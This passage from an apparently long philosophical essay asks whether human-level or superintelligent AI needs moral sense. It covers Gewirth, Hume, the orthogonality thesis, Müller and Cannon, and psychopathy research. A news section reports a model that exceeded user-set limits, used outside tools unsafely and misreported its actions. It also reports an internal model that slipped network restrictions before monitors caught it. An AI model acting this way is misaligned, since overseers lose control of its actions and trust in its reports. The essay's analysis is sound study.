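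Critics most often attack the step from needing something to having a right to it. A chess player needs her queen and tries to keep it, but she doesn't think her opponent has a duty to leave it alone. Bernard Williams argued more generally in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that an agent who claims no right need not be giving others permission to interfere, because the agent may not be laying down rules for other people. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that people can claim rights only where shared social rules already exist, and some societies have had no such rules.

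Others accept that I must claim a right for the sake of my purposes but deny that I must respect yours. Consistency may require me to admit that you must make the same claim for the sake of *your* purposes, but that doesn't obviously give me a reason to care about them. Deryck Beyleveld's *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991) defends Gewirth against dozens of objections, including this one. The usual defence is that claiming a right means holding that other people have a reason to comply, so anyone who bases their own claim on some ground has to accept that the same ground supports someone else's. This seems true of people who claim rights, but it doesn't help against someone who, like the chess player, never claims one.

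*Bounding the impact of AGI* (Kornai, 2014) applies Gewirth's argument to machines. The argument would cover any AGI, since an AGI would act for purposes and reason about them. Kornai proposes turning the argument into a formally verified proof, so that escaping morality would be as impossible for an AGI as squaring the circle with a ruler and compass.

The comparison with geometry is less reassuring than it sounds, because squaring the circle is impossible, whereas an agent can easily act against a valid argument. Kornai recognises this and remarks that people live and function in self-contradiction all the time. He also notes that a machine might fail to recognise human beings as agents whom the principle protects, which is roughly A's problem. The remark about contradiction especially weakens the case that B is less than humanly intelligent. Even if Gewirth's proof were perfect, B would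 be inconsistent in a way that is common among people of normal intelligence.

### Hume's objection and Korsgaard's reply

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argues that we use reason to discover what is true and what causes what, but that all our aims come from our passions. He writes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. For Hume, a desire is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief, such as a mistake about whether some means will work. B has no false beliefs about the claimant, so on Hume's view its reasoning is faultless, and it doesn't want what a kind person would want.

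As Sparks explains, moral judgements seem awkward for the modern theory that descends from Hume's. According to the theory, an action needs both a belief, which aims to fit the world, and a desire, which aims to change it, and no single mental state can be both. Yet someone who judges an act wrong seems to be trying to get something right and also to be motivated by the answer. A follower of Hume can reply that a belief about the act and a separate desire not to do wrong usually occur together, and that B has only the belief.

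In separate essays, Korsgaard replies to Hume that even cleverness needs a rule of reason. Suppose a woman wants to recover from an illness and knows that a medicine will cure her. She has nothing against taking it, but she doesn't take it. She seems irrational, although none of her beliefs is false. If reason can require her to take the means to her end, it does more than establish facts, and followers of Hume need to explain why it can't also assess the end.

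This makes it harder to assume that reason has no authority over action, but it doesn't show that reason favours the claimant, because a rule about taking means to ends applies equally to B's end of saving money. People also revise their goals, but that doesn't settle the question either. Someone who gives up a career for their children has changed an important end, but may have done so by comparing it with something they wanted more. To show that B *reasons* badly, a critic would still need an argument like Gewirth's or Korsgaard's to succeed.

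### The argument from the kind of mind

Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, thinks that AI researchers make an earlier mistake. Hattiangadi (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, objects to the assumption that a machine is as intelligent as a human if it produces intelligent behaviour. She expects that companies will soon build an "ersatz-AGI", a machine that mimics such behaviour without the capacities that make up human intelligence, above all the capacity for moral action. Her argument seems to be this:

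1. A machine is as intelligent as a human only if it has the capacities that make up human intelligence. Producing the right behaviour is not enough.
2. The capacity for moral action is one of those capacities.
3. Therefore, a machine without the capacity for moral action is not as intelligent as a human, however it behaves.

Hattiangadi presented this view in talks in Stockholm in September 2025 and in Copenhagen that December. A recording of the Stockholm talk is online, but only the abstracts have appeared in writing. Hattiangadi mentions a new account of human cognition in both abstracts and a blueprint for a "true and moral AGI" in the Stockholm one, but explains neither. In the Copenhagen abstract, Hattiangadi calls the work "this element", which may mean a short book is coming.

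Hattiangadi could draw on her other work to defend the claim that behaviour is not enough. She has nearly finished a book in which she argues that physical facts alone don't determine what someone means or believes, and that separate laws connect the physical to the mental. If she is right, a machine's outputs can't determine what it means by them, so a machine could write B's memo, word for word, without meaning anything. It is unclear from the abstracts whether her argument about AGI relies on this theory, which is controversial among philosophers.

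The main alternative goes back to Turing, who pointed out that we can't observe other people's thoughts either, and that we normally assume they have them because of how they behave. He was replying to the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who held that a machine would not equal the brain until it could write a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet said "a summer's day" rather than "a spring day". The machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. It adds that "a winter's day" would, but nobody wants to be compared to one. Teachers use such oral examinations to find out whether a student understands something or has merely memorised it. Turing thought that a machine able to keep giving such answers would satisfy most doubters.

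Similar questions would quickly show the limits of agent C, whose rule covers only mistyped reference numbers. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) finds that several modern definitions of AGI likewise treat general intelligence as an ability that a system shows by acting successfully.

Lu defends a more careful version of the behavioural view. A perfect mimic is always conceivable, but scientists look for the best explanation of what they observe and don't have to rule out every conceivable alternative. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people could explain its success by human-supplied rules and a huge amount of calculation, and few credited it with insight. AlphaGo and its successors found new strategies for the board game Go, some of which professional players then studied and adopted. Lu thinks it became reasonable to say that those systems understood Go. By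 the same standard, if a machine handled new moral problems well, worked out principles it hadn't been given and taught people something about ethics, we should credit it with moral capacities.

Someone who shares Hattiangadi's view can answer that we would expect a language model to sound caring whether or not it cared, because it learns from enormous quantities of human writing, including moral writing, and developers then reward it for responses that people like. Its words are therefore weaker evidence of concern than the same words from a person. Lu accepts a similar explanation for current models and does not credit them with any ethics of their own. An oral examination is also better at detecting a lack of understanding than a lack of concern. B would pass it, and could claim to be devoted to the claimant if that helped to cut costs.

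We can learn more from an agent's conduct over a longer period. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* argues that commitment to a norm takes more than a disposition to follow it. A committed agent must at least be prepared to criticise itself, or accept criticism, when it breaks the norm. *Artificial Persons* considers how anyone could tell whether a being without feelings acts *from* justice or only in line with it, and takes Rawls's main concern to be how reliable the disposition is. Observers can to some extent check both how an agent responds to its own violations and how reliable it is; for example, B reveals its lack of commitment when it stops the payments.

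The hard case for the behavioural view is therefore a machine that acts like D in every situation, including ones where acting well defeats its assigned goal, but without anything like D's concern behind its actions. If "human-like" refers to the kind of mind, such a machine is not human-like, almost by definition, and Hattiangadi is right that behaviour isn't enough to decide the question. If it refers to what a system can do, the machine matches D completely. On either reading, she still has to show that moral action is part of human *intelligence* and not some other part of being human, like the capacity for boredom. Her account of human cognition is presumably meant to show this.

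### Four agents and a sensible knave

The table applies the arguments to the four agents, supposing for the moment that each argument works.

| Argument | A (doesn't notice) | B (doesn't care) | C (follows a rule) | D (notices and cares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Excluded, if it regularly misses wrongs | Passes | Excluded | Passes |
| Aristotle's practical wisdom | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Passes |
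| Gewirth's consistency | Not excluded by an honest oversight | Excluded | Applies only if C acts for purposes | Passes |
| Hattiangadi's kind of mind | Depends on whether it could act morally once it noticed | Excluded, if nothing moral could ever move it | Excluded | Passes, unless its concern is mimicry |

Aristotle sets the strictest standard because he requires both good judgement and good character. He compares people who have decent instincts but lack practical wisdom to a strong body that stumbles because it cannot see. That comparison fits A if A means well. C resembles the people he describes who do what the law requires, perhaps out of ignorance, but are still not just people.

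Every argument that excludes B may also exclude some human beings. Hume described one such person, the "sensible knave", in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). The knave agrees that honesty is a good general rule but cheats whenever he can do so safely. Hume thought that the knave was missing the better part of life, but he admitted that it would be hard to find an argument to convince someone who did not already feel repelled by cheating. The knave plans ahead, understands other people and knows what they call wrong. Most of us would say that he has at least ordinary human intelligence. If so, an agent can have human-level intelligence without moral motivation.

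Someone could reply that the knave has the capacity for moral action but doesn't use it, just as a man who never does sums may still know how to add. This protects Hattiangadi's claim only by weakening it, because B might have an unused capacity too. An Aristotelian could instead say that the knave is deficient because he is clever without being wise. That is a reasonable criticism, but it gives us reason to think him less intelligent only if we already count wisdom as part of intelligence.

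A better reply limits the claim to the typical human. Some people can't recognise faces, even their own family's. They are fully human and can be extremely intelligent, but they lack an ability that a description of the human mind ought to mention. The knave may be similar. A machine like B would then resemble some people but not most, and it would be less human-like than D, though its intelligence would not be below human level.

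The knave has plenty of moral competence, so he is not a counterexample to the argument from generality. The patients whose prefrontal cortex was damaged in infancy come closer, because they never learned moral rules and yet scored normally on intelligence tests. But those tests contain hardly any moral problems, so defenders of the argument can say that the patients had a gap in their general intelligence that the tests were not designed to find.

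## Does an agent need moral sense to be powerful?

Hume's knave could miss what is most valuable in life and still run a bank or a ministry. Power is the ability to achieve one's goals, good or bad, so indifference to right and wrong doesn't make an agent less powerful by definition. Indifference might still limit power in practice, if indifferent agents couldn't acquire great ability or if other people stopped them from using it.

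### The orthogonality thesis

People who think an AI could be extremely powerful and have terrible aims usually rely on the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) explains the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* by picturing a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. He claims that more or less every point on it represents a possible agent. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else. His examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and maximising the number of paperclips. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition.

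A very simple planner shows how an agent's skill can vary independently of its goals. Suppose it runs a benefits office where a clerk has mistyped a claimant's reference number. The planner can stop her payments, write to ask for proof that she attended her review, or check the database for a mistake. For each action, it estimates the chance that she keeps her income. It then looks up the value of each outcome in a table and picks the action with the highest expected value.

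In the first table of values, keeping her income is worth +10 and losing it is worth −10. A letter gives her a 60% chance of keeping it, so the letter's expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2. The second table reverses the signs.

| Action | Chance she keeps her income | Expected value, first table | Expected value, reversed table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the payments | 5% | −9 | +9 |
| Write to her for proof | 60% | +2 | −2 |
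| Check the database | 95% | +9 | −9 |

The planner checks the database when it uses the first table and stops the payments when it uses the second. Its estimates and arithmetic are the same in both cases, so it would get the same score on a test of skill. The reversed planner is more malicious than agent B because its goal is for the claimant to lose her income, while B's table would list money saved and have no entry for her.

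The example is easy because the designer stored the values separately from everything else. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), agrees that the thesis is trivially true of agents built like this. Neural networks, evolved programs and human beings have no separate table of values to swap, so he offers other arguments for them. One involves an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that only answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. Anyone could connect the oracle to an ordinary AI with some goal, however bad. The ordinary AI would ask about each available action and choose the one that served its goal best, and together they would be a superintelligent agent with that goal. Someone who thinks that great intelligence excludes bad goals would therefore have to think that nobody could build an oracle, or that it would stop working for anyone with a bad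 goal.

Armstrong also considers the idea that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a few goals, presumably good ones. He points out that this would have to happen even if the designers had bad goals, expected the change and did everything they could to prevent it. That seems unlikely, though he admits it is more plausible that *some* goals would be out of reach.

### What the thesis allows

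Armstrong writes that the thesis is false if "taken literally". An agent whose goal is to become stupid won't remain intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is won't get much done. He therefore defends a restricted version, which covers goals of manageable complexity that don't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He doesn't think his arguments prove this version for machines that people could actually build, so he defends a weaker claim for those machines, that high intelligence constrains their final goals very little.

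Both versions are about which agents are possible, so intelligence and morality could still be related among the agents that exist. If every company trained its most capable models to be kind, the most intelligent systems would also be the kindest, and the thesis would still be true. Armstrong expects particular teams with particular aims to build the first advanced AIs, whose goals would probably cover a small part of the possible range. Bostrom adds that a possible combination of intelligence and goals may not be easy to build.

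The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects what he calls the practical version of the orthogonality thesis. He argues that anyone who accepted it could not regard education and knowledge as ways to make people morally better (quoted in *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum). The philosopher Leonard Dung defends the thesis in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). In a summary of that article, Dung mentions Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception.

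Armstrong's list of counterexamples includes Philipp Lenard, a physicist and committed Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, the army doctor who ran Japan's biological experiments on prisoners. Lists like these are weak evidence, partly because many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had reasons to oppose Hitler that had nothing to do with their intelligence. Even a real correlation between intelligence and morality in people might not hold for machines, because human minds are very similar to one another. Bostrom remarks that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours in the space of possible minds.

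The thesis also allows intelligence to bring moral competence with it. Dung accepts that a superintelligence might give the best answers to moral questions and write the best papers on ethics. He denies only that it would have to care about the answers. So he thinks a superintelligent B is possible, and he can leave open whether a superintelligent A is.

### From moral knowledge to motivation

One well-known argument against the possibility of a superintelligent B relies on motivational internalism, the third premise below. Dung attributes the argument to the mathematician Olle Häggström, who set it out in 2018.

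1. Some moral claims are objectively true.
2. It is possible to know these truths, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something has a motive to do it.
4. Therefore, a superintelligence would have a motive to act morally.

The first premise is moral realism, which Dung doesn't dispute. He notes that in a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted it or leaned towards it. He also accepts the second premise, since few philosophers now think that moral truths exist but are unknowable.

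Specialists are divided on the third premise, with about 41% favouring internalism and 45% externalism. If philosophers' views on realism and internalism were independent, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the actual figure is probably lower.

Many internalists also accept only a weaker claim than premise 3, such as that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might be neither. On many versions of internalism, another desire can also override this motivation. The paperclip maximiser would then be slightly reluctant to kill everyone, but its desire for paperclips could still lead it to do so.

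Dung then grants premise 3 in its strong form, to make his task harder, and argues that it still gives no protection. He takes internalism to be a claim about when someone counts as making a moral judgement, not a prediction that learning certain facts will *cause* a motive to appear. An internalist can therefore accept that B exists and deny only that its memo expresses sincere moral judgements. Similarly, if a machine tells everyone killing is wrong and then turns them into paperclips, the strong internalist will say it never sincerely judged that killing is wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting".

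The paperclip machine lacks sincere moral judgement, but it has every other ability of a superintelligence, and those are the ones that make it dangerous. A defender of the argument could insist that a superintelligence must surpass us at moral judgement too, so the machine isn't one, but this only changes what we call it. Bostrom anticipates this reply and says that an agent could be superb at finding means to ends yet lack whatever further faculty it would need to grasp the moral facts fully. He defines intelligence as he does because he wants to predict what such systems would do.

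Peter Railton's objection is harder to dismiss because it is about how minds learn. Dung reports that Railton suggests learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other, and that he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If Railton is right, a highly capable system would tend to acquire a moral responsiveness that would be hard to remove without damaging its other abilities.

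Dung replies that being able to reason about morality is different from having a goal. This works if Railton's "responsive" means "aware". If it means "moved", Railton is also talking about motivation, and the distinction doesn't help. Elsewhere in the article, Dung says that a successful objection would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. Railton's suggestion could be developed into such an objection.

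Dung's evidence against the need for moral sense comes from reinforcement learning, in which designers specify a reward and the system learns to collect as much of it as possible. This works for more or less any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to earn points by skillfully moving in circles indefinitely instead of finishing the game. Dung says it is unclear whether an equally wide variety of rewards could produce the skills for many complex real-world tasks. If only some rewards could, we could infer something about a system's goals from its skills. He is also unsure how far this evidence applies to systems trained in other ways.

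### Why would reflection stop at the goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a different objection, to how people use the thesis. They set out the standard argument for existential risk (a risk to humanity's survival) in two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, the kind people have, but at a higher level. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which serves whatever goal someone has supplied. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

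Müller and Cannon then try each meaning in both premises. If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout, the second premise becomes doubtful, because people do reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes on ethical grounds. If it means instrumental intelligence throughout, the first premise becomes doubtful. A program that considers only the positions on a Go board is no threat to anyone. To be a threat, it would have to take into account facts outside the game, such as that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. An AI that could take over the world would need to think like the general, and they see no reason why it wouldn't also reflect on its goal.

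Müller and Cannon imagine "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved version of DeepMind's Go program. People who worry about AI readily suppose that it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but not that it could think some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

Häggström's 2018 argument pointed towards moral machines, but in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) he defends the case for existential risk. He replies that the program could consider either thought. Whether it would accept the second, that some things are more important than winning at Go, depends on whether that thought is true. If "important" means "important for winning at Go", the thought is false, and a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe something false. Similarly, he argues, the cleverer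 one is, the harder it is to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

He applies this to a paperclip maximiser that considers preserving ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to. Switching would usually mean fewer, so it keeps its goal. The exceptions are bargains. Suppose a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip in sight unless it adopts ecosystem preservation, and offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser then rewrites its own goal, because doing so leaves more paperclips than refusing.

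Dung gives much the same answer with a more everyday example. If you want your football team to win, acquiring a new goal is bad for that one, because you might join the other side. An obvious objection is that people do change their deepest aims, usually without a bargain of this kind. Dung replies first that our real final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. This seems wrong, since hunger strikers put a political aim above eating. Dung's second reply is that humans and machines may differ, because a process separate from a machine's reasoning can set its goals. This is more plausible, but it makes the conclusion depend on how developers build the machine.

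Häggström's reply also assumes that "better" can only mean "better for my goal". He acknowledges that moral realism might supply a meaning that doesn't depend on what the agent wants. But a Go program could then agree that killing everyone is objectively worse and still need a reason to care, so the argument again depends on whether internalism is true. Müller and Cannon also consider an AI that knows its goal is wrong but has no motive to change it, and say that anyone who relies on this possibility needs to defend it.

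Their argument doesn't rule out a powerful AI that lacks moral sense. They grant that a superintelligence with purely instrumental skills is possible, and that highly capable AI of this sort could cause enormous damage if people design or use it badly. They don't think it would have general intelligence, but that wouldn't make the damage any less serious.

### Petersen's case for ethical superintelligence

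Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, questions whether an advanced AI could have a fixed goal. Even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program, because it doesn't specify whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips too flimsy to use. If a paperclip must have some chance of clipping paper, the machine would also have to leave some paper and some people in existence. Nobody could settle all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

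This creates a puzzle that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. Learning requires a standard of correctness, so a machine that changes its goal without one has changed it arbitrarily and learned nothing. But if the machine corrects its goal by some standard, then meeting that standard looks like its real goal. Petersen answers that the standard is coherence among all the agent's beliefs and desires. For example, a goal that both demands and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres has to change. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. When Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, we naturally say that his values have improved, not just changed.

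The next step is coherence over time. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom takes no position on whether this man is irrational, but thinks he could still be highly intelligent, since he may be excellent at getting what he wants. Petersen disagrees, using Sharon Street's version of the case, in which Hortense has the same quirk and books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. She also has to allow for her Tuesday self knowing every detail of the plan. She seems less like one agent than like two in conflict, and she isn't getting what she wants very efficiently.

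So a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. Petersen then argues that there is no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's. A superintelligence would see this especially clearly, and its reasoning about its own goals could turn into reasoning about everyone's.

Most of the difficulty is in that last step. Hortense has to come to terms with her Tuesday self because that self can ruin her plans, but a claimant with no money and no lawyer can't ruin B's. Petersen himself mentions Allan Gibbard's objection to Korsgaard, that a perfectly coherent Caligula could set out to maximise suffering. The result of seeking coherence also depends on the learner's initial goals. B might start with a vague idea of "savings" and refine it through thousands of difficult cases without ever giving the claimant's income any weight. Petersen claims only that ethical superintelligence is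 more probable than Bostrom allows, and limits this to machines with complex goals. That claim could be right, but nobody should rely on it when building a superintelligence.

### Does moral competence add power?

An agent that doesn't care about morality may still need to know a lot about it. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the case for an amoral superintelligence is strong for the agent's final goal but weak for how the agent pursues that goal. Müller and Cannon similarly suspect that superintelligent planning would require understanding other agents, their intentions and their ethical reflections.

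The clearest benefit of moral sense is better prediction. In the original story, agents A and B both let the payments stop on Friday. Suppose they must also count the cost of appeals. Stopping the payments saves £6,000 a year, but if the claimant appeals and wins, the office saves nothing and pays £4,000 in costs. A sees nothing wrong with the file and puts her chance of winning at 5%, so it expects to gain £5,500 (0.95 × £6,000 − 0.05 × £4,000) by stopping the payments. B has seen that the office made the mistake and puts the chance at 70%, so it expects to lose £1,000 (0.3 × £6,000 − 0.7 × £4,000) and keeps paying her.

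Moral competence has made B more effective and, in this case, better behaved. But B can also identify claimants who are too ill or too badly advised to appeal. If one of them has only a 10% chance of appealing and winning, stopping her payments is worth £5,000 on average. Over a year, B would learn to respect the rights of claimants who can defend themselves and to save money by stopping payments to the others, while A would treat all claimants alike.

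B needs to know what people *believe* is wrong, which can differ from what is wrong. In a society that accepted slavery, someone trying to predict a jury's verdict would need to know the jurors' prejudices, and better moral judgement might even make their prediction worse. Knowing what people believe is wrong becomes more like knowing what is wrong when an agent has to predict how people will react to a new situation or an argument they haven't heard, because it then has to work out what their principles imply.

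Cooperation is the other main benefit. Armstrong thinks nearly any agent has reason to cooperate with others of similar ability, and to learn to negotiate, threaten and cajole. He adds in a footnote that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once doing so no longer served its purpose. A fraudster depends on the same skills. He has to know what sounds fair, when a promise will reassure someone and how guilty a victim will feel about refusing, but he doesn't have to be fair himself.

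In *Imagining and Building Wise Machines* (2024), the psychologist Samuel Johnson and colleagues describe wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis can't solve. They emphasise metacognition, which includes knowing the limits of one's knowledge, taking other people's perspectives and adapting to context. They argue that AI systems are weak at this, and that improving it would help them cope with unfamiliar situations, cooperate, explain themselves and avoid pursuing goals that people don't share. Most of these gains would make a system more capable whatever its goals, including harmful ones. For example, a manipulator who knows the limits of his knowledge and understands his victim's perspective is harder to catch. The safety gains that Johnson and colleagues hope for therefore depend partly on the system sharing its users' goals.

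### When does caring pay?

Motivation itself can add power by leading others to trust an agent. Bostrom points out that an agent may miss valuable deals if nobody trusts it to keep its promises. It could therefore adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let others verify the change. The philosopher David Gauthier made a related argument about people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

Suppose a deal is worth 10 to an agent that honours it and 15 to one that cheats. Before agreeing, the other side has some chance *p* of detecting an agent that plans to cheat, in which case it refuses and the cheat gets nothing. A cheat can therefore expect 15 × (1 − *p*), which is less than 10 whenever *p* is above one third. So honest agents do better if agents can read one another's goals fairly well. Otherwise, an agent can gain by seeming honest while planning to cheat, and a more capable agent may be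 better at this.

An agent that benefits from honesty does so by keeping its promises to those who have something to offer. Members of a criminal gang, for example, can be completely honest with one another. The claimant has nothing to trade, so an agent that became honest for this reason might have no scruples about how it treats her. The benefits of honesty give the agent a motive to keep agreements, which is a small part of moral sense.

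Caring can also make an agent less powerful. In another LessWrong post, the pseudonymous A. Nobody argues that a moral AI would lose to an amoral one, just as Superman would lose to the villain Zod if the story weren't written for Superman to win, because Superman has to protect bystanders while Zod can do whatever works. This is probably right for a single fight to the finish in which neither side can get help, since an agent with more options can't do worse if it chooses well. But most power in human life depends on help from other people, who may refuse to help someone known to do whatever works.

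### Power that others permit

An agent's raw power, meaning what it could do if nobody interfered, differs from its permitted power, meaning what other people allow it to do. A surgeon who loses her licence keeps her skill but is no longer allowed to operate.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a fairly clear example of an agent becoming more powerful without a matching gain in moral sense. The model was designed for long, difficult tasks with little human help, and OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the plan after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes carried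 on without asking permission, or turned to outside tools and services when this could be unsafe.

GPT-6.1 Astra was also less reliable than its predecessor at reporting its actions to users. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and communicating its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI plans to find the cause of the problem and keep refining the underlying model.

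These reports contain no evidence that the model lacked ability. Part of the trouble may have come from an improvement, since OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", the tendency to give up before finishing a task. Jain described a difficult balance between pushing through obstacles and staying within bounds. The model's conduct has kept it from users, at least for now. The evidence is OpenAI's own account of its tests, but a company has little reason to invent a fault that delays its product.

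The case supports the idea that permitted power requires some good conduct, but it doesn't show that the conduct has to come from moral sense. OpenAI wanted a model that stays within its authority and reports honestly. Agent B could do both while stopping the claimant's payments, because its managers had told it to cut costs. Agent D might do worse on such a test, because it restores the payments when the office's procedure says to stop them. If D had no authority to do that, an evaluator who checked only whether it stayed within scope would mark it down for the act that shows its concern for the claimant. People may later withdraw B's permission, but only after someone finds out what it has been doing, which takes time.

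Permission also matters only while people can enforce it. Mint reports that on 20 September a different OpenAI model, an internal one meant to train without internet access, found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. An agent that could prevent people from stopping it would have much less need of a good reputation.

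## Does moral sense depend on emotion or consciousness?

Agent D restores the claimant's payments because it cares that she is about to lose her income. A person who cares in this way usually feels something, such as sympathy for the claimant or indignation at the office. If D couldn't care without such feelings, developers couldn't add ethical intelligence to an AI on its own, as they might add planning or arithmetic. The AI would also need emotion, and perhaps phenomenal consciousness (subjective experience).

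Emotion and consciousness are separate requirements, although people often confuse them. Someone looking at a plain white wall is conscious of it but may feel no emotion. A machine might have a state that does much of what fear does in people, such as interrupting its current task and making it look for a way out, without feeling afraid. Philosophers disagree about whether that state would be fear.

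### Feeling and reasoning

Sentimentalists hold that moral judgement depends on emotion. Hume thought that we disapprove of a cruel act because sympathy with the victim gives us an unpleasant feeling. In his view, we can use reason to work out what happened and what will follow, but not that the act was wrong. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) discusses a modern version from the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno, who thinks that nobody can use the concept "morally wrong" correctly without a firm grasp of when certain emotions are appropriate.

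Rationalists hold that we can work out what is right by reasoning, and that the conclusion can move us to act. In the *Groundwork*, Kant imagines a kind man whose grief has left him with no sympathy for others. The man still helps people in need because he thinks it is his duty, and Kant says that his actions now have true moral worth for the first time. Kant does allow one moral feeling, respect for the moral law, but he thinks reason produces it, so it doesn't depend on a warm temperament.

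Sentimentalism can be a claim about what a moral judgement is, about how people learn to make one, or about what gets them to act on it. If people need emotion only to learn morality, a machine might learn it some other way. If they need emotion only to act, an unfeeling machine could judge as well as anyone and turn out like agent B. An unfeeling machine would necessarily lack moral competence only if emotion is part of moral judgement itself. Most of the evidence comes from people with unusual emotional lives.

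### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose symptoms include a lack of guilt and empathy. Many psychopaths have normal intelligence, so they look like real versions of B.

Much of the research uses the moral/conventional task, which psychologists first developed for children. Participants judge moral violations, such as hitting a classmate, and conventional ones, such as talking in class. They say how serious each act is, why it is wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Even young children usually say that hitting would still be wrong but talking would not.

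In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British high-security hospitals. Only the other patients made the usual distinction. The psychopaths were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong. Blair had expected them to say that hitting, like talking in class, would be acceptable if a teacher permitted it. Instead, they said that talking, like hitting, would be wrong even with permission. He suggested that they were trying to show they had learned the rules because they wanted to leave the hospital. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* notes that the study was influential, and some philosophers took it as evidence that psychopaths don't understand what makes an act morally wrong.

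In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tested whether 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy could tell which acts were moral wrongs. They told the prisoners in advance how many moral wrongs there were, so nobody could make a good impression by condemning everything. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts, but intelligence and some individual components of psychopathy helped to predict it. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

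The later study is more convincing on this point because it had a larger sample and removed the reason to exaggerate. But a prisoner could pass by knowing which acts *other people* consider moral wrongs, and B might pass the same way.

The task may not measure whether someone understands morality. It assumes that moral wrongs are more serious than conventional ones, that they don't depend on authority, and that they are wrong because they harm victims. *Psychopaths and blame* gives counterexamples. Pinching someone hurts, but it is probably less serious than parking across a motorway entrance at rush hour. The rule against punching people is moral, yet boxers can waive it. Some moral theories, such as the view that God's commands make acts right or wrong, also base morality on authority. Someone who answers unusually on this task may therefore have an unusual idea of morality rather than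 none.

Other researchers have asked people separately what they judge acceptable and what they would do. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students answered both questions about ten moral dilemmas. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially traits involving a lack of emotion, more often said that they *would* harm someone for a greater benefit, but they were no more likely to call it acceptable. This looks like a difference in motivation rather than competence, though the students were only saying what they would do in imaginary situations, and probably few of them were psychopaths.

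The distinction is less clear in other groups. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review, describes a study in which American online workers judged dilemmas either by their own standards or by what they thought society would accept. Psychopathy should have been related equally to both kinds of answer if people with psychopathic traits merely misunderstood society's standards, but only to their own judgements if they knew the standards and rejected them. The results suggest that both happen. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found no meaningful connection between offenders' total psychopathy scores and their moral decisions, but separate components of psychopathy were related to those decisions in different ways. People described as psychopathic may therefore fail to care for different reasons.

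### Damage to the brain

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, helps process emotion. Adults who suffer damage there usually grew up with ordinary emotions and an ordinary moral education, so studying them can show what happens when someone loses part of their emotional life after learning right from wrong.

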